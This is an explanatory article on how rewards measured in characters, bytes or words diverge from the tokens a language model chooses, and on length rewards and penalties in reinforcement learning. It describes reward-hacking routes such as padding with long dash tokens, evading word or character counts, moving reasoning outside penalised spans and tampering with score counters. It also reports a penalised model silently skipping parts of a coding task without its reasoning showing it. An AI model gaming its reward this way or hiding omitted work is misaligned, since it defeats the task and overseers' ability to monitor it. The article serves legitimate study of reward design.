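# Mismatched units between what a reward measures and what a policy controls

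## What it means for a reward and a policy to use different units

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program tries something, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots.

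A reward measures a quantity such as characters of text, seconds or completed attempts, but the policy's choices often come in different units. For example, a language model writes in chunks that may hold one letter or a dozen, while a reward based on answer length may count letters. This mismatch is usually harmless. It becomes a problem when the model can change how many letters each chunk holds, because it can then raise its reward without doing the task better.

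### The reinforcement-learning loop

Training runs as a loop. At each step the program, called an agent, observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings change in response, the agent receives a reward, and the next step begins. An episode is one attempt, from the start to the end of the task or a time limit. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the loop with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

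Even in this toy example, the reward summed over an episode counts diamond-steps rather than diamonds. A diamond that arrives with twenty steps left adds about twenty points, and one that arrives at the last step adds one.

The policy is the rule that picks the next action from what the program has observed. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and it usually gives each possible action a probability instead of choosing a single action. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm changes the network's internal numbers so that actions that led to better-than-average rewards become more probable. This change is called a policy update, and training consists of many of them. Only the reward determines which actions become more probable, so anything the designers wanted but did not include in the reward has no influence.

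The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor that shrinks rewards further in the future. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return. We can compare policies by their values, and training is meant to increase J.

### Tokens, characters and bytes

A language model's action is a token. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) defines tokens as the pieces into which a model breaks all its input and which it strings together to make its output. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of spaces. A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens and joins tokens back into text.

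*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) describes how a language model generates text. The tokenizer turns the text so far into a list of numbers, one for each token. The network then computes a probability for every entry in its fixed vocabulary, which typically has 32,000 to 128,000 entries. A selection rule picks one entry, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. In reinforcement learning terms, each pick is a step and a finished answer is an episode.

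Byte-pair encoding, the most common way to build a tokenizer's vocabulary, starts with single characters or bytes. It merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new entry, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers chose. Frequent strings therefore get their own entries, while rare ones stay in pieces. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" with the space before it is a single token, but "flugelhorn" is split into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". Counting the leading spaces, the first word has 8 characters in one token and the second has 11 in four.

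Characters are the letters, digits and signs a reader sees, and computers store them as bytes. UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses a varying number of bytes per character. *Lossless Tokenizer via Byte-level BPE with Tiktoken* (2023) gives examples of one byte for the letter "a", three for a Japanese character and four for a cat emoji. Many tokenizers start their merging from bytes because the 256 possible bytes can represent any text. The distinction between characters and bytes hardly matters in English, where most characters take one byte, but it matters a good deal in other scripts and in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

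### Conversion rates

The reward unit is whatever the reward counts or divides by, such as characters. The action unit is the smallest thing the policy chooses, such as a token. The conversion rate is the number of reward units that one action unit yields, in this case characters per token.

People often treat this rate as a constant. OpenAI gives users an estimate of about four characters per token in English, which is reasonable for ordinary English. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports averages from about 3.6 to 4.7 across four models and a range of poems, stories and reference texts, with English Wikipedia near 4.5.

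In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran ten tokenizers on 50 samples of each of eight kinds of text. For most models, the rate varied by nearly a factor of ten, from emojis at the lowest to essays and program code at the highest. The rate also differed between tokenizers on the same material, by roughly 20 to 50% for most kinds of text and by 100% for emojis and the digits of π.

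Some of this variation is outside a policy's control. *Reverse-Engineering the OpenAI's GPT-5 Tokenizer* (Yesilyurt, 2026) reports that an Arabic passage took 70 tokens with an older OpenAI tokenizer and 21 with a newer one, while an English passage took 20 with both. Such differences make it harder to compare systems by token counts, but a model in training can choose only which tokens to write, not which tokenizer to use.

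A little arithmetic shows why that choice matters. Suppose a policy takes T actions, and action number t yields c_t reward units. The score counts

M = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T,

and the average conversion rate is M/T. If every action yields the same amount c, then M is simply c times T. Counting characters instead of tokens then multiplies every score by c, much as quoting wages in pence multiplies every wage by 100, and whichever policy came out ahead before still comes out ahead. It may still be a bad idea to reward length, but the choice of unit has not made it worse.

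If actions differ in what they yield, the score depends on both the number of actions and their average yield. A policy that can choose among them can raise its score by choosing actions that yield more, as well as by taking more actions.

The pull on the policy is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose a model picks each token a with probability p(a), regardless of what came before, and the reward is the number of characters. The expected rate, c̄, is the sum of p(a)·c(a) over the vocabulary. A network normally stores one adjustable score per token and converts these scores into probabilities, by a formula called the softmax. The effect on c̄ of nudging the score of token a upward is then

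p(a) × (c(a) − c̄).

Tokens longer than average are pushed up, and shorter ones are pushed down. If all tokens have the same length, the bracket is zero for every token and there is no push. The push is also multiplied by p(a), so a token that the model almost never writes is pushed only faintly at first, however long it is. A token that would greatly increase the reward can therefore go unused for a long time.

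### One hundred tokens, paid by the character

A hypothetical model can write up to 100 tokens and earns one point per character. Its designers chose this reward because they want informative answers and have assumed that more text carries more information. At 4.5 characters a token, 100 tokens of ordinary prose earn 450 points. If the vocabulary contains a token that stands for 80 dashes, writing that token 100 times earns 8,000 points, nearly eighteen times as much, but gives the reader no information.

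Such tokens appear in Yesilyurt's list of the longest entries in the vocabulary of OpenAI's recent models, which includes one for 80 dashes followed by a space, one for 112 dashes and one for 128 spaces. Byte-pair encoding produces them because program code is full of indentation and ruled lines. *Batching BPE Tokenization Merges* (2024) reports that the first merge in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o joined two spaces into one token, and the second joined two of those pairs into a run of four. At that rate, seven doublings turn one space into 128. The paper also reports that every run of 1 to 79 spaces ended up with its own entry.

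The model can also raise its reward without resorting to dashes. In the figures from *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, averaged 3.92 characters per token on a poetry collection and 4.70 on analyses of stories. At one point per character, 100 tokens of poetry would earn 392 points and 100 tokens of story analysis would earn 470. A designer reading the output would see slightly more long words and might not suspect the reward.

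The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general weakness as compression: a scoring rule gives many different behaviours the same score, and the differences it ignores can cause damage. For example, a character count gives 8,000 points to both 8,000 characters of careful reporting and 8,000 characters of dashes.

A penalty per token can push a model away from the filler that a reward per character encourages and toward text so dense that people struggle to read it. Suppose an answer must convey ten particular facts and the model loses one point per token. It loses 200 points if it writes ordinary prose at 20 tokens per fact, but only 120 if it writes clipped notes at 12 tokens per fact. Because the content is fixed, the model scores higher by packing more of it into each token. The designers wanted some of this compression, but past a certain point the model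 drops articles, then explanations, and may replace "flugelhorn" (four tokens) with "trumpet" (one) if the fact check doesn't catch the change.

Both are exploitable gaps, meaning the policy can raise the reward by changing the conversion rate or the count without doing better on the intended task.

### Three patterns

Even when M is counted correctly, a policy can inflate it by raising either T or M/T, since M is their product. A third kind of fault arises when M is counted incorrectly.

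The policy may change the conversion rate between its units and the reward's. With the dashes, the model still writes 100 tokens, but each token earns 80 points instead of 4.5.

The policy may change how many units there are to count. Without the 100-token limit, the model doesn't need dashes to earn a higher reward. It can keep writing normal prose at the normal rate, and 10,000 tokens of that earn 45,000 points. The same thing can happen with steps or whole episodes if the policy can influence when they end.

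The reward may also miscount the units the designers had in mind. A programmer who means to award one point per character, but measures the stored text in bytes, awards three points for each Japanese character and four for many emojis. This error does not depend on the policy, so the scores would be wrong even if the model never changed its behaviour. Training might well lead the model to use more emojis, though.

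The patterns need different fixes. A designer can fix the first by giving reward in the action unit, or by making every action yield the same amount of what the reward measures. Neither change stops a model from writing without end, which takes a length limit or a length penalty. If the count is wrong, a programmer has to correct it.

### When a proxy reward is hackable

Reward hacking is the general name for getting a high reward in a way that the designers did not intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two rewards: the true reward, which captures what the designers want, and the proxy, which is what training uses. Write J₁ for the value of a policy under the true reward and J₂ for its value under the proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies,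 if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The true reward and the proxy are a hackable pair if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. The pair in the 100-token example is hackable, with π as the policy that writes dashes and π′ as the one that writes prose.

A proxy reward that uses different units from the true reward does harm only if it ranks policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues show this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning these rooms is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, but the proxy gives one point per room. The proxy never ranks two sets of rooms the wrong way round, because any two rooms together are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it gives two points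 for the attic and bedroom and one for the kitchen alone, while their true worth is 2.5 and 3. The true worth of a proxy point varies between rooms in both versions of the house, but only in the second does it vary enough to reverse a ranking.

A constant conversion rate never makes an unhackable reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they rank all policies in the same order, and multiplying every score by the same positive number, as a counting error that doubles every score would, doesn't change that order. A rate that the policy can change makes a reward hackable if some choice raises the count and lowers the true value. A count that the policy can raise by going on longer also makes it hackable if going on longer makes the result worse, as does a counting error uneven enough to reverse a ranking.

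The definition also covers mismatches that nobody would call an exploit. For example, a model might answer questions in English and Arabic, with a reward that weights each correct answer by the number of tokens in the question, say 20 for English and 70 for Arabic. One policy correctly answers 90% of the English questions and 60% of the Arabic ones, while another correctly answers 60% and 80%. With equal weights, the first policy wins by 75% to 70%. With token weights, the second wins by about 76% to 67%. Neither policy exploited the reward by altering the questions, but the weighting pushes training towards Arabic, which may be a serious fault.

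The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies when the policies under consideration include a continuous range in every direction, as they do when a network can adjust all its probabilities freely. Only two kinds of reward pair are then unhackable, those in which the rewards are equivalent and those in which one reward gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and the reward supplies the weights. A reward per token gives every token the weight 1, and a reward per character gives token a the weight c(a). Unless the weights agree, some shift in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. For example, ten tokens of 80 dashes each make 800 characters, and 100 tokens of prose make 450, so the prose is longer in tokens but shorter in characters.

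This also settles the case of harmless padding. If the filler raises the proxy and leaves the true value unchanged, the two policies don't meet the definition, which requires a strict reversal. But adding a trace of some real fault to the padded answers lowers the true value slightly while the proxy stays ahead. When probabilities can be adjusted freely, a nearby policy like this always exists. For a choice among a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward in a non-trivial way, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a small missing condition to that result. This is of limited help in training a neural network, which is not a choice from a short list.

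A hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked in practice. Skalse and colleagues make this point and cite experiments by Pan and co-workers, who built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five. The definition of hackability covers every pair of policies, including ones that no training run would reach. It also does not measure the damage, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that a hackable reward may lead to a policy that performs well or badly.

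*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, such as the model before training, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In one test case, traffic control, average speed tracks commuting time under typical human driving, but the policy trained on speed did worse than the human drivers. The number of characters per answer fits this description well. In ordinary prose, longer answers tend to hold more information, so a designer who checked would find the correlation, but it breaks down once training starts optimising for length.

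### Why tampering is a different fault

When the model writes dashes, the character counter works as designed and correctly counts 8,000 characters. A different kind of failure occurs if the model tampers with the counter, for example by overwriting the file that stores the total. The score of 8,000 then doesn't correspond to any written characters.

Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as improper influence on the process that produces the reward. They distinguish the intended reward from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives, and describe two ways an agent can make them differ. It can alter the reward function, for instance by changing the code that computes the score, or it can alter the function's input, so that correct code runs on false information. One of their examples of the first is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary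 code by making a particular sequence of moves in the game. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. They don't count merely gaming a reward function as reward tampering.

Better units would not stop an agent that can edit its own score, because it could edit a token count as easily as a character count. Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach defends against tampering, but it does not affect the dashes.

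Skalse and colleagues call the distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering whose effects show up in the state it observes. They also treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, since the corrupted reward serves as the proxy.

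## Characters and tokens: rewards and penalties for length

Developers include length in a language model's reward because readers may want answers of a certain size and because every token takes computing time to generate. Most such rewards penalise length, and a few set a target. A small public training run shows how a target measured in characters can go wrong when the model chooses tokens.

### A target of twenty characters

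The undated post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward for a summary was

R = −|20 − number of characters|.

A 20-character summary scores 0, the maximum, and each character above or below 20 lowers the score by one point. Nothing else affects the score, so 20 characters of nonsense would also score 0.

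The training algorithm was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares a model's answers with one another. The model wrote eight summaries of each Reddit post, and GRPO turned each reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards).

Training then favours the summaries with positive advantages. The run also included a weak penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from their starting values.

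The software's default settings allowed up to 256 tokens per summary. Before training had covered 1% of the dataset, the model was filling all 256 tokens with random numbers, whatever the Reddit post was about. All eight summaries then had the same length and the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the character count no longer influenced the model. Only the KL penalty was left to optimise. The divergence soon fell to about 0.05 and stayed there, while the reward remained flat.

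The post gives the final length as 256 tokens in one place and 256 characters in another. Both figures can be correct if each token was a single digit. In that case, the model would have gone from the usual 4.5 or so characters per token to one, which raises the score of any summary that runs to the token limit. 256 tokens of prose come to about 1,150 characters and score about −1,130, while 256 digits score −236. This would be an exploitable gap, because the score rises without the summary getting any better.

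However, −236 is a poor score. An ordinary 57-token sentence would have earned about the same, and stopping after four or five tokens would have earned close to 0. The model got stuck far from the best available reward, which looks more like failed training than a successful exploit. No comparison run used a target in tokens. Such a run might have collapsed too, since any reward based only on length gives all eight summaries the same score once they hit the limit. The post suggests a lower token limit, a stronger KL penalty or a second model that penalizes incoherent text, none of which changes the reward's unit.

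### A token penalty, step by step

Length penalties matter most for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, trained such models on maths problems with the reward

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)).

For each problem, the model writes eight answers, and a program checks whether each final result is correct. Accuracy is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The program then takes the correct answers and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation s of their token counts, with the chain of thought included. Each correct answer gets a standardised length,

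z = (token count − μ) / s,

which is negative for answers shorter than the mean and positive for longer ones. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1. The designer chooses α, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, to set the strength of the penalty.

Suppose four of the eight answers are correct and take 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,200 tokens. The mean is 900 and the standard deviation is about 224, so the values of z are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With α = 0.4, the four correct answers get rewards of 0.92, 0.84, 0.76 and 0.68, and the wrong answers get 0. A correct answer gets more than 0.6 however long it is, so its reward is always higher than a wrong answer's.

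The training algorithm then subtracts from each reward the average of the other seven. In this example, the longest correct answer ends up with 0.68 − 0.36 = 0.32, so training still makes it more probable. If all eight answers are correct, with two at each length, the average of the other seven rises to 0.82. The longest answers then end up with about −0.13 (calculated before rounding), and training makes them less probable. On problems that the model reliably solves, the rewards differ only because of length, so training favours shorter answers.

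The mean and standard deviation come from the model's current answers, so they shrink as the answers get shorter. The average penalty on a correct answer therefore stays near α/2, and the pressure to be shorter than average doesn't fade.

Arora and Zanette deliberately left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, because it would cancel their choice of α. Suppose all answers to a problem are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest answer earns α/2 more than the average, and rewards spread this way have a standard deviation of α/√12. Its advantage is therefore

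(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73,

and α has dropped out. A penalty meant to be faint pushes as hard as a severe one. When they put the division back as a test, answers shortened quickly and accuracy fell sharply.

### What shorter answers cost

Arora and Zanette tried the penalty on two open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using 3,200 maths problems and about 100 rounds of training. In the revised version of their paper, the larger model at α = 0.1 cut its token use on MATH500, a standard set of maths problems, from about 4,000 to 2,600 and lost 2.2% in accuracy. At α = 0.2, it used 27% fewer tokens on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question competition, and lost 4% in accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it used 83% fewer tokens at the same setting.

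Answers to easy questions can be shortened the most. When asked for 1 + 1, the original 7B model wrote more than a page about apples, number lines, Roman numerals and the Peano axioms. After training at α = 0.4, it reasoned for three sentences. But the same setting was too strong for harder problems. In the first version of the paper, it reduced the 7B model's accuracy on MATH500 from 93.3% to 83.3%.

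Some of the saving did not come from the penalty. In the first version, the 7B model saved 1,221 tokens per MATH500 answer at α = 0.1, but a run with no penalty (α = 0) also saved 704. Arora and Zanette later traced the saving at α = 0 to the training software, which averaged the loss over the tokens in each response.

They also proved that the penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealised setting, where the model can give any response any probability and every problem has at least one correct response. Their revised proof also shows that the best policy gives the shortest correct response. Because the checker evaluates only the final answer, that response would usually be the answer without any reasoning. Real networks often need the written steps to get the answer right, so at some point further shortening has to reduce accuracy.

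A cruder penalty shows this cost clearly. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a run in which Llama-3.2-1B, another small model, earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.005 points per token, whether or not the answer was correct. At that price, 200 tokens cost as much as a correct answer earns. After 50 training steps, the average GSM8K answer had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average score, leaving aside the KL penalty, went from

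0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209.

The reward rose while the model got worse at maths, as in the formal definition of a hackable reward. The policy raised the reward by writing fewer tokens, and the figures give no evidence that it packed more into each one.

*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked how length penalties come to reduce accuracy during training. Early on, shorter answers were more often correct than longer ones, so the length penalty and the accuracy reward favoured many of the same answers. This correlation weakened as training continued, but the pressure to shorten stayed the same. Stronger penalties also lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. The paper describes a shift from removing redundant reasoning to thinking too little.

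However, the loss of accuracy may come more from the training algorithm than from the penalty. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest penalty, a reward of zero for any response over a fixed length, and shortened the responses of a 7B reasoning model by over 70% without losing accuracy. At first, the model learned nothing from nearly half of the problems, because all 16 of its attempts at each one scored zero, mostly for being too long. The method discards problems on which every attempt earns the same reward, and it standardises advantages across the batch instead of within each problem. It also allows larger updates to rare tokens such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. With these changes, more elaborate penalties only moved the model along the same trade-off between length and accuracy. Discarding problems with identical rewards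 would not have saved the run that ended in random numbers, because it would have left no data to train on.

In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) do find a benefit in changing the penalty's shape. They object that standardised lengths put as much pressure on hard problems as on easy ones. Their reward for a correct answer is 1 + α/L^γ, where L is the token count. With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, an answer of 300 tokens earns 0.068 more than one of 600, but one of 7,000 earns only 0.008 more than one of 10,000. Their 7B model scored 55.7% on AIME with 9,056 tokens per answer, while their run of Arora and Zanette's method scored 48.7% with 9,721. With only 30 questions, the AIME result is weak evidence for ranking the two methods, and the gap on GSM8K was under one percentage point.

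### Shortcuts and undisclosed hints

In early 2026, two researchers looked for side effects of length penalties other than lost accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model, on 2,400 of Arora and Zanette's maths problems, with the same reward formula and eight answers per problem. The strongest penalties cut the model's output to about 15% of its original length. In the runs they checked, accuracy on the 2025 AIME stayed about the same.

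In one test, the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of 2,500 tokens that contained a single error, "independant". Before training, it recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps at α = 0.4, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the failures, it had judged the text a paragraph at a time and reported no mistakes. With 100 attempts per model, the drop is about 2.3 standard deviations, which is suggestive but not conclusive. When told to work step by step, the trained model went back to checking every word.

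In a second test, the model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. The penalised model often made the change correctly but stopped before copying the rest. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, performance recovered fully. The model was making the edits but skipping the copying, and its chain of thought did not show that it would leave anything out.

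The researchers also tested whether a model's chain of thought discloses the use of a hint. They asked the model a multiple-choice question, first on its own and then with a hint such as a Stanford professor's opinion. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought cited the hint as a reason. Models trained with a stronger length penalty cited the hint as a reason more often. This held for Qwen3-4B, an 8B model from NVIDIA, and the models that Arora and Zanette had trained.

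Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, that a length penalty makes models less open about hints, but they measured openness differently. They searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention counted. The 2026 experiment used a language model as a judge and counted only reasoning that said the answer depended on the hint. A response that says "the professor thinks it is B, but I should work this out myself" and then answers B would count only under the keyword search. A length penalty could plausibly remove many such remarks, which would lower the keyword count without making the model less honest. After adjusting where the hint appeared in the prompt, the 2026 researchers applied the keyword method and reproduced the earlier figures for all but one model.

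Brevity explains at most part of the increase. Shorter answers were more open in some length ranges even before training, but the researchers estimated that 59% of the improvement in the most heavily penalised Qwen3-4B remained after they accounted for length. They found no convincing cause for the remaining improvement.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, lists length penalties among the reasons to expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor. The hint results are evidence against this, but only for small models and one kind of test. The silent omissions in the coding test support the concern.

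### Fewer tokens for the same reasoning

A model can reduce a token penalty by dropping steps of its reasoning, or it can keep the steps and write each one in fewer tokens. The second option increases the amount of reasoning per token, which the model could do by dropping grammar, using denser notation or switching to another language. The model could also move the reasoning to a part of the response that the penalty does not count.

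Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tested the first three by giving models 31 instructions about how to reason. The table shows accuracy and average tokens per response on a set of university-level maths questions.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 81%, 586 tokens | 81%, 324 tokens | 74%, 552 tokens |
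| Be concise | 80%, 415 | 78%, 227 | 77%, 443 |
| Do not use proper grammar | 79%, 189 | 77%, 173 | 68%, 217 |
| Only use numbers or equations | 79%, 222 | 77%, 130 | 63%, 304 |
| Respond in Chinese | 75%, 326 | 76%, 311 | 74%, 363 |
| Only give the final answer | 42%, 10 | 48%, 8 | 43%, 20 |

When GPT-4o wrote without proper grammar, it used 68% fewer tokens than when it thought step by step, and lost two points of accuracy. Claude did almost as well with only numbers and equations, but Llama lost 11 points. Dropping grammar and using dense notation can save many tokens, at least in some models. But a model that drops its grammar may also skip some steps, and these figures don't show how much of the saving comes from each.

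Lee and colleagues also found that nearly all 31 instructions fell on a single curve of accuracy against token count. Whatever the style, a model tended to succeed on a given question if its response exceeded a certain number of tokens (about 53 for one sample question) and fail if it didn't. A style that carried much more reasoning per token should have been well above the curve. This suggests that most of the easy reductions in length come from cutting redundant text and that clever encoding adds little.

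The evidence on languages is mixed. *EfficientXLang* (Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra, 2025) tested three open-weight models on maths problems, asking them to reason in seven languages other than English, and reports token savings of 20 to 40%. DeepSeek R1, which stayed in the requested language most reliably, used 44% fewer tokens in Korean, 21% fewer in Chinese and 8% fewer in Turkish. After GPT-4o translated the reasoning into English, it was still shorter than the models' original English reasoning, so the tokenizer cannot account for the whole saving, and the models seem to have reasoned more briefly in other languages.

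On the easier MATH500 problems, DeepSeek R1 lost no accuracy when it reasoned in languages other than English. On the 2025 AIME, its success rate fell by 12.5% on average relative to English, and by 25% in Korean, the language that saved the most tokens. Some combinations saved no tokens, and Turkish took 12% more tokens than English on one set of competition problems.

*Mythbuster* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a popular claim that Chinese prompts save up to 40% of the tokens in programming work. Three models attempted 50 bug-fixing tasks in English and in Chinese. MiniMax-2.7, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5 used 1.28, 1.09 and 0.98 times as many tokens in Chinese, respectively. All three fixed fewer bugs in Chinese, by 4.5 to 9.9 percentage points. After dividing by success rate, tokens per completed task were about 38%, 50% and 15% higher in Chinese, in the same order. The sample is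 small, the authors ran no significance tests, and technical errors removed up to 11 of the 50 Chinese tasks.

These results are compatible. Ahuja and colleagues changed the language of the reasoning and counted its tokens, while Ren and colleagues changed the language of the task description and based their ratios on prompt tokens. In agent work, prompts contain a lot of program code and earlier output, which change little with the language. Neither study used reinforcement learning, so they show what a policy might gain by switching language but not that a length penalty would make it switch.

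The fourth route, moving reasoning outside the counted part, has the least evidence. Arora and Zanette prevent it by counting the whole response. A penalty on the chain of thought alone would let the model reason in its final answer instead. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) shows that the two parts can change length separately. In a run without a length penalty, the final answers grew rapidly while the chains of thought stayed about the same length, which the paper attributes to a reward that favoured longer responses. In a run with a penalty, both parts grew moderately, but that run did not test whether reasoning had moved from one part to the other.

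Some newer penalties cover only part of a response. Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, penalise a stretch of the reasoning and vary the penalty per token by up to 10% either way. The penalty is lower for passages that a classifier labels as forming constraints and higher for repeated sentences. Responses became 3.13% shorter than under the unweighted penalty, at the same accuracy of about 62%. The length figures cover whole responses, so the reduction accounts for any text that moved out of the penalised stretch. A policy could in principle learn to write in whatever style gets the lowest penalty from the classifier, but it would gain little because the penalty per token varies so little.

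### Penalties in tokens, characters and words

A token penalty uses the same unit as the model's actions and roughly tracks the cost of running the model. The number of characters in each token doesn't affect the score, but the model can still score higher by writing densely.

A character penalty is closer to measuring how much a reader has to read, at least within one language, but it favours tokens that hold few characters. This effect could be large between languages. Ren and colleagues cite a count for GPT-4o's tokenizer of about 1.33 characters per token in Chinese and 4.75 in English. At those rates, a 200-token English answer has 950 characters and a 220-token Chinese answer has 293. The English answer gets a smaller token penalty, but the Chinese answer gets a much smaller character penalty, although it takes more computing to produce and an English-speaking user may not be able to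 read it. Abbreviations can have the same effect. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told to abbreviate and wrote "Slvng" for "Solving". This saves two characters but may use extra tokens, as rare strings often do.

Word penalties are even easier to evade if the program counts words by splitting text at spaces. In another example, Claude followed an instruction to leave out spaces and wrote "TheorderofagroupZnisthesame", which such a program would count as one word. It would also count a long Chinese sentence as one word, since Chinese does not put spaces between words.

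None of this shows up when models are only following instructions. Lee and colleagues set limits in words, letters, tokens, reasoning steps and Chinese characters, and all the limits produced nearly the same trade-off between token count and accuracy. But a model following an instruction gets no reward for finding a loophole, as it would in training.

The penalty's formula also affects how much the unit matters. If every token held exactly 4.5 characters, switching Arora and Zanette's penalty from tokens to characters would multiply every length, along with the mean and standard deviation, by 4.5. These factors cancel in z, so no reward would change. Under the flat penalty in *Selective Latent Thinking*, the same switch would make the length penalty 4.5 times as large relative to the reward for a correct answer, unless the designer lowered the penalty per unit to match.

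None of these experiments shows that reinforcement learning trained a model to choose tokens for their length in characters. The run that ended in random numbers comes closest, but the only evidence that its characters-per-token ratio changed is one ambiguous figure. A proper test would train two copies of a model, one with a length reward measured in characters and the other with an equivalent reward measured in tokens, and record the characters per token of both throughout training.

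## Text and token sequences: when many choices produce the same string

A reward program usually receives finished text, but the policy chooses tokens, and many token sequences can produce the same text. This happens because byte-pair encoding builds longer tokens from shorter ones and keeps both in the vocabulary. The tokenizer always encodes a given text as the same sequence, called its canonical sequence, but the policy can generate the others too.

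Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, use the word "Tokens" as an example. With the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, its segmentations include:

- Tok + ens (two tokens, the standard sequence)
- Tok + en + s (three tokens)
- T + o + k + e + n + s (six tokens)

All three sequences produce the same six letters, but the conversion rate falls from three characters per token to two and then to one. A reward for correctness, or for the number of characters or bytes, is the same for all three, so it doesn't favour any of them in training. A token penalty would be three times as large for the six single letters as for the standard sequence.

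Geh and colleagues counted 52 segmentations of "Tokens" and more than 10²⁶⁷ of their paper's abstract. Llama 2 still assigned about 99.6% of the total probability for "Tokens" to the standard segmentation. Models are trained on text that a tokenizer has already split, so the training data normally contains only standard segmentations. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that models still assign some probability to the alternatives. Occasionally an alternative is the most probable segmentation. Gemma, a small model from Google, assigned a probability of 0.518 to "tongue + less" and 0.474 to the standard "tong + uel + ess".

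Long outputs depart from the standard sequence more often than short ones. When Geh and colleagues let three models write without a prompt, the share of fully standard outputs fell as the outputs grew to 128 tokens. Most of the non-standard outputs were program code or text in languages other than English. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with the common types of tokenizer, once a sequence becomes non-standard, it stays non-standard whatever tokens follow. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the sequence non-standard, 88% of 128-token outputs would be fully standard, but only 37% of 1,000-token outputs would be.

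### Training on tokens the model never chose

In the simplest training setup, the program that generates answers passes its tokens directly to the trainer. Agents, which are models that call tools over many turns, usually work through an interface that exchanges text. The trainer then has to split the stored text into tokens again, and these may differ from the tokens the model produced.

*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) gives the example of "The", which the Qwen2.5 models can write as a single token or as T + he. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.9 as its first token and "T" a probability of 0.001, then samples T + he and earns a better-than-average reward. An update on the sampled tokens raises the score of "T" in proportion to 0.999 and lowers that of "The" in proportion to 0.9. An update on the re-tokenized text, where "The"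 is a single token, raises the score of "The" in proportion to 0.1 and lowers that of "T" very slightly. This second update reinforces a token the model did not sample and ignores its choice of "he" after "T".

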